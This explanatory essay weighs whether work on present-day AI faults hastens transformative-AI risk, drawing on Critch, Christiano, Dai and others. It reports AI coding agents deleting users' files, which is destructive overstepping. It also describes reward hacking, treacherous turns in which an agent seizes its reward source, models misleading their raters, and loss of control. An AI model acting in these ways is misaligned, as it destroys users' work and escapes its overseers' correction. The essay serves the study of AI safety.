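# Does work on present-day AI harms hasten the risks of transformative AI?

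## What the question asks

Some research on artificial intelligence (AI) safety deals with faults in systems that people already use, such as chatbots that state falsehoods, classifiers that discriminate, and programs that damage the data they work on. Other research deals with the far more powerful AI that companies are trying to build, and with the catastrophes it might cause. Fixing today's faults makes AI products more useful and easier to sell, and some researchers argue that this speeds the development of the more dangerous systems. Others think that the safety of later systems depends on these fixes.

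A 2026 case shows where the disagreement starts. On 10 July, the investor Matt Shumer reported that an AI agent, a model that acts on a computer by running commands, had erased most of his Mac's home directory, the folder that holds a user's personal files. According to *Incident 1671* in the AI Incident Database, a public register of AI failures, Shumer had given OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol a cleanup task in Codex, the company's programming tool, using a mode that gives the agent considerable autonomy. A helper process got a folder's location wrong and ran a command that deletes a folder and everything in it. Many of the files were gone by the time Shumer stopped it.

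OpenAI looked into a handful of such reports. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, said the deletions mostly happened when users had granted full access and were running the agent without a sandbox, which limits the files an agent can change. He said the model had tried to use HOME, the computer's name for the home directory, as a label for a temporary folder, and then deleted the real home directory by mistake. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* reported that the company promised extra safeguards and began to steer users towards safer permission settings. Other companies' agents have similar accidents. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, reported that Anthropic's Claude Code had deleted 48,000 files in less than two minutes.

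Engineers can train a model out of some of this behaviour. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report for an earlier model, describes one attempt. Codex models had been more likely to try something destructive when they came across changes the user had made during the task. OpenAI therefore trained the model with a simulated user who kept making conflicting edits, and rewarded it for leaving those edits alone.

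A fix of this kind protects people's work but also gives them less reason to watch the agent. Someone who trusts an agent not to destroy anything can leave it running overnight and give it larger jobs, and a firm that would have refused to buy the product may now buy it. The model is then used more and supervised less, even though it is no more capable than before.

### Robustness, side effects and reliability

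*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), by researchers from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, set out much of the vocabulary for this kind of work. It defined accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour caused by poor design of AI systems, and illustrated five research problems with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase because the quickest way to the mess leads through it (a negative side effect). If it is rewarded for seeing no mess, it might disable its own vision (reward hacking, or scoring well in training by exploiting the grading instead of doing the task). It should treat a stray sweet wrapper differently from a stray phone, although nobody has time to check every such decision (scalable oversight). It should try out ways of mopping without ever putting a wet mop into an electrical outlet (safe exploration). Habits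 it learned in an office might be dangerous on a factory floor (robustness to distributional shift, which occurs when the conditions of use differ from those of training).

A side effect is damage that a system does on the way to its goal because nobody told it to avoid that damage. A designer who rewards the robot only for moving a box has implicitly given the vase no value. Nobody can list in advance everything a robot might damage, so Amodei and colleagues looked for a general penalty on disruption. The crudest version deducts points for the distance d(s, s₀) between the world's present state, s, and its starting state, s₀. A robot under that rule would resist all change, including changes that other people make and changes that would have happened anyway. A better version compares the present with the world as it would have been if the robot had stayed passive. But passivity is hard to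 define, because a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box may do more harm than one that keeps going.

Robustness is a system's ability to keep working properly on unfamiliar or hostile inputs. Amodei and colleagues require that a system still perform well much of the time on unfamiliar inputs, and that it detect when it is performing badly so that it can act cautiously or ask a person for help. Speech recognisers of the period often met neither requirement. Those trained on clean recordings transcribed noisy speech badly, and with high confidence.

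Reliability is how consistently a system does a task correctly in ordinary use. It matters most for agents that work alone. If an agent has a 1 per cent chance of making a destructive mistake on each task, and the mistakes are independent, it has about a 63 per cent chance of making at least one in a hundred tasks. Capability, by contrast, is what a system can do when it works, whether or not it is safe.

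Real failures rarely fit a single category. By Sottiaux's account, the loss of Shumer's files was a failure of reliability, a simple mistake in carrying out a command. But OpenAI had also found, in its safety report on GPT-5.6, that the model went beyond what the user intended more often than its predecessor GPT-5.5 did, though still at a low rate. That behavior is closer to the vase example.

Amodei and colleagues deliberately chose problems that occur in existing systems, where researchers can run experiments. Much of the public discussion at the time was about superintelligent machines with badly specified goals, and they thought such extreme scenarios led to imprecise speculation. They also expected the same problems to become more serious as agents gained autonomy and moved into more complicated surroundings, so work on them would help against both near and distant risks. They were open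 about the commercial side, writing that success would help the field build more useful systems. They added that one of their proposals, training an agent that sees its reward only occasionally, would probably be useful to machine learning regardless of its effect on safety.

One variant of that proposal was to train a model to predict the reward and use its predictions where the real judgement is missing. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) relies on the same idea to train a model towards answers that people rate highly. Developers begin with a language model that has learned to continue text. It produces several answers to the same request, and people mark the one they prefer. The developers use many such comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, which gives every answer a score r. They usually fit the scores so that the probability of a person preferring answer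 A to answer B equals 1/(1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))). Equal scores then mean even odds, and a two-point lead for A means that people prefer it about 88 per cent of the time. Finally, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

RLHF is affordable because people have to judge only a small share of the answers. But the score is an estimate of what people would approve of, and people sometimes approve of wrong answers, so a model can learn to please people instead of helping them. RLHF is a form of alignment work, meaning work on getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend. It also makes a model much more pleasant to use, and researchers still dispute how much it sped up the whole industry.

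### Transformative AI and the worry about it

Transformative AI is AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, including AI able to replace human researchers. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) predicted that superhuman AI would have a larger effect than the industrial revolution within a decade. Replacing researchers is especially important in forecasts like this one because AI that does AI research can speed up the development of its successors.

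The main worries are loss of control and misuse. Control is lost if a system pursues goals its developers did not intend and people can no longer correct it or switch it off. Misuse occurs when someone with bad intentions uses a capable system that follows their instructions. Developers now plan for both. GPT-6 Astra is the first model OpenAI has rated "Critical" for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools and access it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI says it strengthened its protections against harmful actions by the model, whether from misuse or misalignment.

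It is uncertain how soon transformative AI might arrive, but some estimates have become very short. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, revised its estimates in November 2026. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines a "superhuman AI researcher" as AI that a company would rather rely on alone than have the best human researchers in the world and no AI. All six authors think such AI will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Before the revision, even the most bullish of them gave only a 50 per cent chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

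The biggest single reason Lifland and colleagues gave was an estimate by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR judged that Anthropic is making progress at about twice the historical rate, and guessed that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues translate this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Even in the most aggressive version of their own model, the chance of such a speed-up by that date had been less than 4 per cent. Their simple extrapolations now put the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher between July 2027 and the middle of 2028. In the runs of their full model that reproduce the speed-up, the median arrival date is February 2027.

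Much here depends on one estimate about one company, and the range is wide. METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3. The authors published in a hurry and say the modelling may contain errors, though they doubt that these would overturn the conclusion. They also believe that companies are not on track to align such a system. If they are even roughly right about the date, small shifts in timing matter a good deal. A three-month acceleration removes a quarter of the remaining time for someone who expects researcher-replacing AI in a year, but less than 1 per cent for someone who expects it in thirty.

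### What "accelerating risk" can mean

People who say that safety work accelerates risk may have any of three things in mind:

- dangerous capabilities exist sooner;
- companies deploy systems sooner or more widely, where deployment means putting a system to use, either with the public or inside the company that built it;
- a catastrophe becomes more likely.

All three are comparisons with what would have happened otherwise. The counterfactual effect of a piece of work is the difference it makes compared with what others would have done without it. This effect may be close to zero if a competitor was about to publish the same fix.

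Stopping an AI agent from deleting files it shouldn't widens deployment without raising the model's peak capabilities. It might lead to new capabilities indirectly, if the extra sales pay for more research or if a more dependable agent helps the company's own engineers get more done. Each of those steps needs separate evidence.

Research can hasten dangerous AI and still lower the risk of catastrophe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that without a certain line of research dangerous AI would arrive in four years and bring a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe. The research improves today's products, companies release them more widely, investment grows, and dangerous AI arrives six months early. Losing half a year of preparation raises the chance of catastrophe to 12 per cent. But the research also produces a technique that still works on the dangerous system and prevents a third of the catastrophes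 that would otherwise occur. This lowers the chance to 8 per cent, less than it would have been without the research.

If the technique had prevented only a tenth of the catastrophes, the chance would have been 10.8 per cent, and the research would have raised the risk. To lower the risk, the technique would have had to prevent more than one sixth of them. In general, the research lowers the risk when f is greater than Δ/(p + Δ), where p is the original chance, Δ is the increase from lost time, and f is the fraction of catastrophes that the technique prevents. Much of the disagreement about present-day safety work is in effect about the sizes of Δ and f, neither of which anyone can measure directly.

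Even a net increase in risk would not settle what researchers ought to do, because the harms of today's systems matter in themselves. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* gives the example of a classifier that makes a wrong medical diagnosis with such confidence that no doctor reviews the case. The error hurts the patient whatever happens to AI later. Amodei and colleagues wanted to prevent small accidents for their own sake, and also to keep the public's trust in automated systems. Researchers would therefore need to weigh any added risk from transformative AI against these benefits.

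Critics of work on present-day AI harms argue that it makes AI more profitable and easier to release, and so brings dangerous systems sooner. Its defenders hold that the safety of later systems depends on it. Others think that only some of the work hastens dangerous systems, and they favour research that adds more to safety than to capability.

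## The case that fixing today's faults brings dangerous AI sooner

Critics argue that fixing today's faults brings dangerous AI sooner in two ways. First, a system that fails less often attracts more customers, whose money pays for the computing power and researchers used to build a stronger model. Second, company leaders and officials hold a system back while they can see something wrong with it, so repairing the visible fault removes their reason to wait.

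In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023), the physicist Michael Nielsen argues that "practical alignment work is accelerationist". He writes that it makes today's systems "far more attractive to customers", easier to build other products on, more profitable for investors and "far more palatable to governments". He compares AI with nuclear weapons, arguing that if bombs went off at random, nobody would build them and humanity would face no nuclear threat.

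### How a better product pays for a stronger model

Higher sales bring in revenue and help a developer raise more from investors. Its next model is then larger and better trained than it would otherwise have been. This can happen even if everyone involved is careful about safety.

Suppose, for illustration, that a developer triples its computing power every year, and that revenue from a set of fixes keeps that power 10 per cent higher than it would otherwise have been. The developer then reaches any given level of computing power ln 1.1/ln 3 ≈ 0.087 years early, or about a month. A gain of 1 per cent is worth about three days. A single fix therefore has little effect through revenue, but a body of work that turns an unusable system into a popular one could have a large effect. The effect on the industry is smaller if the new customers came from a rival, because the rival then has less to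 spend.

A shorter loop runs inside the company and doesn't depend on customers. In *Safety isn't safety without a social model*, Critch (2024) argued that AI companies almost instantly use any better method of getting a system to do what people want, both to ship products faster and to build better tools for their own developers.

Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, added a reason to expect little protection from alignment work. He thinks the fundamental danger of superintelligence is the power it will give people, which could make dangerous technologies easy to create whether or not the system itself escapes control. On this view, alignment work shortens the time to prepare and prevents only a small fraction of the possible catastrophes.

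### An earlier launch at the same failure rate

The most precise version of the argument is about when AI systems are deployed. In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, Andrew Critch (2020) rated ten fields by how much a contribution to each would help keep AI from posing risks as grave as human extinction. He gave robustness to unfamiliar inputs one point out of ten, the same as preference learning, which includes RLHF. He expected companies to use progress on robustness mostly "to help roll out more AI technologies into active deployment more quickly". He also thought that people in the field seldom consider how society will use what they build. He wrote that alignment research in general speeds up the deployment of powerful systems, which leaves society less time to agree on treaties about them.

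Critch gave low marks to only some work on present-day harms. He gave side effects four points and fairness six, though he called the scores entirely subjective. Research on side effects dealt mostly with accidents that hurt a system's own users. He cared more about harm to outsiders, especially harm that arises when several systems interact, because courts struggle to punish damage with no single responsible party. He scored fairness higher partly because it makes engineers think about society as a whole.

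Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop RLHF, commented on Critch's post to ask whether Critch was assuming that companies release a technology once it reaches a certain level of reliability. Critch said that he more or less was. He argued that progress on robustness "mostly just moves deployment-day a bit earlier in time" rather than making a system more reliable when it is released.

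A hypothetical product fails on 8 per cent of tasks today, and its developer will ship it when the failure rate reaches 1 per cent. If ordinary engineering halves the rate every six months, that will take 18 months. If a researcher now publishes a fix that immediately halves the rate to 4 per cent, the product ships after 12 months instead, still failing on 1 per cent of tasks. In general, a fix that multiplies the failure rate by k brings the launch forward by 6 × log₂(1/k) months, so removing a tenth of the failures (k = 0.9) brings it forward by about four weeks.

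Christiano thought it more plausible that developers weigh several qualities together. They might, for example, ship when the sum of reliability and speed is high enough, so the fix would lead them to release a more reliable but slower product. To extend the example, suppose the developer gives reliability a weight of w and speed the rest, and progress on both is measured in units of six months' ordinary improvement. The fix adds one unit of reliability, which raises the overall score by w units and brings the launch forward by 6w months. The product misses w units of ordinary progress, so at launch it is 1 − w units more reliable than it would have been. In every case below, the launch without the fix comes in month 18 at a failure rate of 1 per cent.

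| What decides the launch | Launch with the fix | Failure rate at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability alone (w = 1) | Month 12 | 1% |
| Mostly reliability (w = 0.9) | Month 12.6 | 0.93% |
| Reliability and speed equally (w = 0.5) | Month 15 | 0.71% |
| Something other than reliability (w = 0) | Month 18 | 0.5% |

Critch replied that reliability dominates real decisions so strongly that treating it as the only factor feels roughly correct, which puts him at the top of the table. He gave no data, and the importance of reliability probably varies between products. The maker of a surgical robot has to convince a regulator that the machine is reliable, while a chatbot company may release when its rival does. If a company's launch date is fixed, fixing a fault doesn't bring the launch forward, so users get the whole benefit.

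The result also changes if the developer keeps improving the product after launch. Even with a strict threshold, the product that ships in month 12 has a failure rate of 0.5 per cent by month 18, when it would have launched at 1 per cent without the fix. From then on, users meet half as many failures per task. But the earlier launch also adds six months of failures before the product would otherwise have been on sale. If the developer moves its engineers to new features as soon as the product meets the threshold, the rate stays at 1 per cent and the lasting benefit disappears.

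Improving a system after release helps with faults that people can survive and repair. A company can patch an agent that deletes folders, but it may get no chance to patch a system that has escaped human control. For the disasters that concern Critch, how safe a system is on its first day matters most, and companies do not set commercial thresholds with those disasters in mind. He calculated that a person must be about 99.99994 per cent sure that each operation will avoid some terrible outcome to be just 55 per cent sure that a million operations all will.

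Christiano thought this kind of calculation favoured robustness research. Critch had asked how anyone could know that an operation that was safe the first thousand times in a controlled setting would be safe a million times as the setting changed. Christiano pointed out that answering this question is basically the goal of the field Critch had given one point. Another commenter, Nisan, would have accepted Critch's view if any product that could pass a company's internal review without provoking lawsuits were also aligned enough not to end the world. Nisan doubted this, and concluded that alignment needs special effort because the market may not supply it.

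Critch's own conclusion is milder than the example might suggest. He thought only that robustness research has little direct value for humanity's long-term fate, and he did not want people to fear it for shortening timelines. He also considered it unneglected, because companies cannot sell AI products without robustness and so already have a strong commercial incentive to work on it. That incentive limits the harm outside research can do. If the company in the example would have found the same fix by itself two months later, it would still have reached 1 per cent in month 12. The outside researcher would then have moved the launch only if the company's engineers used the time they saved to fix something else.

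A company's safety threshold for releasing a system can be much too low for everyone else, because the company bears only part of the harm. David Krueger (2023), in a talk called *Sociotechnical AI safety*, called the result a "ditch of danger". Developers have no incentive to deploy a badly aligned system, but as alignment improves, the system becomes useful and the incentive to deploy it becomes huge, although nobody can yet trust it. *Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023) calls this a dangerous valley, in which a system is safe enough for the developer to release but not safe enough for the release to benefit society.

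Krueger gives the example of a person who could make a billion dollars from a system with a one in a million chance of killing everybody. That person accepts a very small risk of death in return for a fortune, but across a population of eight billion the same gamble amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, and about 700,000 such gambles would make extinction as likely as not. An improvement that only brings a system into the valley does harm, so the work does good only if further improvements bring the system out on the far side before companies deploy it.

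### Solving the problems that leaders can see

Krueger's developer may know about the danger and go ahead because other people bear most of the risk. *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025), by Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has written about AI risk for many years, discusses dangers that decision-makers fail to recognise. Dai calls a safety problem legible if it is obvious or understandable to company leaders and government policymakers, who are then unlikely to deploy an AI, or let others deploy it, while the problem appears unsolved. An illegible problem is obscure, hard to understand or hidden in a common blind spot, so there is a high risk that they will deploy the AI, or let others deploy it, without a solution. Dai uses two categories for simplicity but says that legibility comes in degrees.

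His examples of legible problems include an AI that states a desire to cause human extinction, or one that helps terrorists build biological weapons when asked. Most companies would hold back a model that did either. He was reluctant to give examples of illegible problems, because most readers would not understand them or would dismiss them as unreal. He later published a list of problems that he had tried to make more legible. Many are philosophical, and one is whether AI systems can reason competently about philosophy.

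If leaders wait to deploy AI until the legible problems appear solved, and overlook the illegible ones, then solving the last legible problem sooner brings deployment forward and leaves less time to work on the illegible problems. Dai concluded that, from the standpoint of existential risk, work on highly legible problems therefore has low or even negative expected value, much like work on capabilities. Work on illegible problems does not bring deployment forward, because leaders are not waiting for those problems to be solved.

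Suppose a legible problem takes four years to solve and an illegible one takes six. Leaders deploy in year four, when researchers have done two-thirds of the work on the illegible problem. If extra staff solve the legible problem a year sooner, leaders deploy in year three, with the illegible problem only half solved. But if somebody convinces them that the illegible problem is real, they wait until year six and deploy a system with neither problem.

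This is why Dai thinks making a hidden problem highly legible is "almost as good as solving it". He ranks it above direct work on such problems, because researchers are unlikely to solve a problem that few people understand, and would struggle to get any solution deployed if the system's makers saw no need for it.

Such success can make further work on the same problem harmful. The example could include a third problem, still hidden from leaders, that will take eight years to solve. While leaders overlook the six-year problem, work on it does not affect the deployment date. Once they are waiting for a solution, researchers who find it in five years bring deployment forward by a year, which leaves a year less to work on the third problem. Dai wants organisations to watch for the point at which their work becomes harmful, and to switch to other problems then instead of continuing out of habit.

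Dai applied the point to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence. He thinks it concentrates too much on one danger, a takeover by misaligned AI. After a breakthrough in alignment, he argues, the public and policymakers would consider the institute's case invalid and see no reason to keep holding AI back, even though many less visible problems would remain.

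The example also shows a limit of the argument, which is that the deployment date depends only on the legible problem that takes longest to solve. If leaders are waiting for a solution to the six-year problem, a team that solves the four-year problem in three years does not hasten deployment. A researcher therefore has to know which problem is the bottleneck to know whether a piece of work does harm in this way, and that is hard to tell when many problems are open at once.

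Dai traced the idea to his reaction when the philosopher Joe Carlsmith joined Anthropic to work on alignment. Dai had often said that he wanted more philosophers in the field, yet the news made him feel inexplicably bad. One commenter used the same example to argue against him. Carlsmith's work would include the model spec, which sets out how a model should behave. The commenter thought it extremely unlikely that Anthropic would slow down because of a poor spec, so Carlsmith's absence would make the spec worse without delaying dangerous AI.

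Several commenters doubted more generally that leaders wait for visible problems to be solved. Dai told one of them to replace "legible" with "actually likely to gate deployment", and said the conclusion would still follow. It does, but the claim is now much narrower because it excludes visible problems that don't delay deployment, and these may be the majority.

### What each route assumes

The usefulness route requires that a fault is costing the developer sales and that nobody else would have fixed it soon. The developer must then spend the extra revenue on training, and a shortage of money must be part of what limits the next model. All of this could hold even if nobody in the industry were cautious about safety.

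The permission route requires leaders who are careful about the dangers they can see but unaware of others. The fix must remove the last visible obstacle while serious dangers remain. Somebody must also be ready to use a delay to work on those dangers, because a delay does little to solve problems that nobody is working on.

The argument also holds only if the hidden problems cannot wait until after deployment. One commenter suggested that most of the philosophical problems Dai raises could wait if the AI still accepted correction. Dai worries that the people correcting it may be badly wrong about morality.

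The routes also apply to different fixes. Customers will pay for an agent that leaves their folders alone. Few people buy a chatbot because it refuses to help with biological weapons, but a company may be unwilling to release one that does help.

Researchers who work on current models can accept Dai's logic and still think their work worthwhile. They may believe that the problems they work on are illegible because executives do not yet understand them. They may also expect today's hidden problems to become obvious as AI grows more capable, so it makes sense to have solutions ready. Dai is pessimistic about this happening with the philosophical problems.

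Both routes also depend on an earlier arrival being worse, which Critch thinks is often but not always true. Computing power may build up during a delay, and a system invented late could suddenly use all of it, a danger known as an overhang. He was also happy that OpenAI had released GPT-4 so quickly, because it helped the public understand what AI could do.

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, objected to the form of Dai's argument. He criticises popular fixes such as RLHF for making the hidden problems worse, but he is suspicious of any argument that a plainly good change is bad because people will respond to it badly. He wrote that the standard reply to such arguments is that "good things are good", though he did not necessarily endorse it. His suspicion is reasonable, because the same reasoning would count against almost any improvement that helps a product sell. Taken to the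 extreme, it would justify putting faults into AI systems on purpose, since a model that failed constantly would never be released.

Dai answered that the familiar case against capability research has the same form. Wentworth saw a difference because capability researchers directly build something dangerous, whatever other people decide to do. Dai questioned this, arguing that a theoretical advance builds nothing by itself and that even a finished model does harm only if someone deploys it too soon or fails to secure it. He added that capability researchers defend their work by saying that good things are good, since everyone eventually wants an AI that is both safe and highly capable.

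Dai's reply shows that the pattern is not a fallacy. Anyone who counts other people's bad responses against capability research has to count them against safety research too. But the reply does not show that the bad responses to a particular fix outweigh the good the fix does. A safety fix prevents some harm by design, so it makes things worse overall only if the responses cause more harm than it prevents. Neither Dai nor Critch recommends leaving products broken. Dai wants researchers to move to problems that fewer people can see, and Critch still advised people who worry about extinction to study robustness for what it would teach them.

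## The case that fixing today's faults lowers later risk

Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, and in a 2023 essay he defended that work against the charge that it had done more harm than good. He argued that solving simple alignment problems prepares researchers for the dangerous ones and hastens dangerous AI only a little.

### Easy problems before hard ones

In 2015 Christiano already thought that the simplest plausible way to align an AI was to train it on people's judgements of its actions. He also expected problems with this approach, because people cannot foresee the consequences of every action, and a system might behave well until it is strong enough to stop anyone correcting it, which researchers call a treacherous turn. But before 2017 most of the researchers he talked to took no interest in these problems, because they thought human judgements were too expensive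 to train on. Nobody could try the more ambitious methods either, since they all depended on learning from expensive feedback.

Christiano argues that researchers can study some failures properly only in systems that no longer have simpler ones, and that they learn more by building a system and watching it fail than by arguing about it. If both claims are true, somebody has to put basic solutions in place before the field can make much progress on the hard problems. He adds that few people will listen to a proposal for fixing a speculative flaw in RLHF if nobody has built RLHF or seen the flaw.

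Wei Dai takes up this argument in a footnote to *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*. He would dispute how much the harder problem depends on the easier one and asks whether, even if it does, other, less legible problems would be safer and more valuable to work on. This is a good question about problems that people can study without improving a product. It has less force if Christiano's second premise is right, because progress is slow and hard to check on a problem that nobody can yet experiment on. One of Dai's commenters suggested that trying to solve a problem that leaders partly understand is a good way to make it more legible.

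Christiano found a different objection more compelling, that RLHF was not worth hurrying before the methods that build on it could work. He had expected those methods to start working on fairly small language models, but he underestimated the necessary size by a factor of roughly 100. Researchers could have left RLHF to others and spent those years on ideas that suited small models.

Others object that RLHF hides problems because it trains a model to stop behavior that looks bad but leaves bad behavior that looks fine. Christiano answers that researchers can still train models without RLHF, and that they can also train a model on weak judges' ratings and have stronger judges check the result, which gives them realistic examples of a model misleading its raters.

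The argument fails if training on human judgements can never be extended to systems much more capable than people. Christiano concedes that this would be a powerful objection, because most of the benefits he claims would then be unreal, but in 2023 he thought the case for it weak. In November 2026, after joining OpenAI's board, he was more guarded. According to *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he thinks that fixing reward hacks and building better graders will help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. The hope is that AI systems will find the solution themselves during a period of very fast progress. On that plan, today's fixes matter mainly if they make those systems trustworthy enough to do the research.

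### Tools and engineering skill

Several proposals for supervising stronger systems share components with RLHF. In debate, two AI systems argue for different answers and a person decides who is right. In recursive reward modelling, AI assistants help people judge another system's work. Both need a way to learn a reward from an overseer whose time is expensive, and RLHF provides one. Implementing such ideas also takes engineering skill, which people acquire through practice. Christiano concludes that work on RLHF makes later methods easier to build, even ones that look very different.

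He contrasts this with a safety community that avoids every problem whose solution would make AI more useful. Its members might do no engineering, and would be poorly prepared to implement a method when it mattered. One of Dai's commenters complained that some people are already so afraid of advancing capabilities that they never learn which ideas are practical. Another had the opposite impression, that the field has lost more through harmful advances than through missed opportunities, but admitted that this would be hard to study without bias.

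But the same skills also help build stronger models. OpenAI's safety team had to create a lot of infrastructure for training large language models before it could apply RLHF to them. Christiano thinks the better objection to his old team's work is that safety-minded people helped train language models at all, and that their use of RLHF matters less. Anyone who counts the team's engineering experience as a benefit must also count its contribution to stronger models as a drawback.

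Even experiments meant to demonstrate a danger can advance capabilities. A commenter on Christiano's essay imagined two researchers studying treacherous turns in a small system. Their agent learns to seize control of its own reward, and stops once they penalise it for coming close to doing so. The researchers then reward it for exploring as well. It keeps away from the reward's source for a long time while it learns about its surroundings, then suddenly seizes control again. The experiment demonstrates a treacherous turn, but it also shows that rewarding exploration makes agents more capable. Christiano replied that the way to get such a demonstration is to give a weak system a motive to cheat a weak overseer, which doesn't require new capabilities.

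### A small share of the field

Safety researchers are a small fraction of the people working on AI, they are not trying to speed up progress in its capabilities, and each extra person adds less when many are already working on the same thing. Christiano infers that safety researchers accidentally contribute only a small part of that progress.

Christiano estimated the size of this effect in a discussion of an essay by the AI safety company Conjecture, which had criticised him. He guessed that safety researchers make up 1 to 10 per cent of all AI researchers, and that each advances capabilities 10 per cent as much as someone working on them directly. He also guessed that advancing capabilities by a month does 10 times as much harm as advancing safety research by a month does good. If the share of safety researchers is 10 per cent, a month of work by all of them would bring capabilities forward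 by 1 per cent of a month, or about seven hours. Multiplying that 1 per cent by 10 gives harm equal to a tenth of the work's benefit.

The result depends heavily on B. With C fixed at 10, the harm as a share of the benefit is:

| Push on capability compared with direct work (B) | Safety researchers are 1% of the field | Safety researchers are 10% of the field |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 1% | 10% |
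| Equal | 10% | 100% |
| Ten times | 100% | 1,000% |

Christiano himself puts the harm near 1 per cent, because he thinks better chips, experience with products and a growing workforce do more than research to shorten the time to dangerous AI. He also warned that avoiding risky topics does substantial harm, because researchers who give up 30 per cent of the possible topics crowd into the rest. He guessed that this does at least two to four times as much damage as doing less of everything. But by his account many people in the safety community think B is about 1, and closer to 10 for good alignment work. He agreed that a B of 10 would make the side effect a major consideration in choosing projects.

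These figures are estimates, not measurements. They are also averages, and Christiano accepts that they can be wrong for a particular case. A field that usually has little effect on capability may still produce one technique that changes the industry, and RLHF is the obvious candidate.

### Work that others would soon have done

When Christiano's team developed RLHF, it had little effect on anyone's revenue, and he thought training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well as RLHF. As models improved, the technique became more valuable and more companies had a reason to invent it themselves. If a fix becomes commercially important only when others are about to find it anyway, finding it early does little to hasten dangerous AI.

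Conjecture's *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023) argues against this reasoning. It argues that few people worked at the cutting edge of machine learning, and before ChatGPT they were under little market pressure, so an idea that was obvious to Christiano might have gone unused for years. Conjecture's example is chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Conjecture says a small circle around AI Dungeon, a text game run by a language model, knew the technique for a few years before it spread. Christiano disputed this history. He said the labs had discussed the idea many times, and that it became popular roughly when models became good enough to benefit from it.

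Conjecture also argued that a small early advance has large effects later, because progress compounds. In its example, a discovery attracts an extra $2 billion of investment, growing at 20 per cent a year. After ten years it becomes $12.4 billion, but everyone else's investment has also grown sixfold. If the total was $200 billion at the start, the discovery adds 1 per cent to it both then and a decade later.

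Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who has worked at Google DeepMind, made the general point in the comments on *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* that if capability grows exponentially, the time an advance saves doesn't depend on when it occurs. If capability C follows dC/dt = kC, an advance that multiplies C by 1 + ε brings every later level forward by ln(1 + ε)/k. If capability grows by 20 per cent a year, a 1 per cent gain brings later levels forward by about 20 days. Conjecture had drawn a graph in which a "small" early increase hastened catastrophe dramatically, but Shah pointed out that the increase equalled between a third and a half of all the remaining progress.

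Conjecture's claim holds if growth is faster than exponential, as it might be once AI speeds up AI research. If each doubling of capability takes half as long as the one before, a 1 per cent gain in capability removes about 1 per cent of the remaining time. That is 36 days if dangerous AI is ten years away and less than four days if it is one year away, so early fixes would bring it forward by more than later ones. A researcher at AI Impacts, a group that studies the history of technology, reported preliminary data on AI and other technologies in which a large advance had no apparent effect on the later rate of progress. The dataset was small, and the group had not done a rigorous statistical analysis.

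Another weakness of the argument from replaceability is that it shrinks the benefit along with the harm. If others would soon have developed RLHF, safety researchers would soon have had it to build on. One of Christiano's critics remembered people defending RLHF research as work that probably would not have happened otherwise. Christiano answers that his team did the work before it had much commercial value, so safety research got a head start and the industry gained little. That answer fits a technique developed years before it has commercial use, but not a fix for a fault that customers are already complaining about.

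Conjecture would put the burden of proof on anyone who speeds up AI, because money and prestige reward people for finding reasons to do so and one group can act without the consent of the others. Shah replied that alignment researchers mostly face the opposite pressure, from colleagues who disapprove of capability work and from their own discomfort at adding to the danger. In the same discussion, Conjecture said its main worry was deliberate capabilities work in the name of safety, not the side effects of safety research. Its rebuttals are therefore weaker against someone who is only fixing a fault.

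### What survives of a delay

Christiano's overhang argument also starts from the observation that somebody will eventually fix the faults. If nobody fixes them now, people underestimate what AI can do and invest less. When they discover their mistake, they invest quickly from a lower base, and progress is faster and more abrupt. He also believes that safety research is worth much more when researchers have nearly dangerous models to study, so a delay now may shorten the later period when that research is most useful.

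Suppose capability rises steadily and would become dangerous in month 24, but all progress stops from month 12 to month 24. Progress then either resumes at the old rate or runs at three times that rate until capability rejoins the old trend.

| | AI becomes dangerous | Delay that survives | Time with models beyond the month-12 level |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | Month 24 | – | 12 months |
| Delay, then normal growth | Month 36 | 12 months | 12 months |
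| Delay, then rapid catch-up | Month 28 | 4 months | 4 months |

With normal growth, the full year of delay remains. With rapid catch-up, only four months of it remain, and researchers gain a year with weaker models but lose eight of their twelve months with the strongest ones. They are worse off if a month with the stronger models is worth more than a month and a half with the weaker ones. If AI would not have become dangerous until month 48, rapid catch-up would have returned progress to the old trend by month 30, and none of the delay would remain.

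Christiano's own estimate lies between these cases. He thought it plausible that making AI look a year more advanced in 2023 would bring dangerous AI forward by only half a year. If later years are twice as valuable as present ones, the gain and the loss cancel out. He still thought faster progress had probably become harmful on balance around the time of GPT-3, though less harmful than it seemed.

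AI development might not fully catch up after a pause. In AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* (2023), Zach Stein-Perlman argues that developers learn from each large training run how to do the next one, and that AI products bring in money, data and talent that would be missing after a pause. Large projects also take time to organise. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in computing power adds about a year to the time between starting a project and releasing the product.

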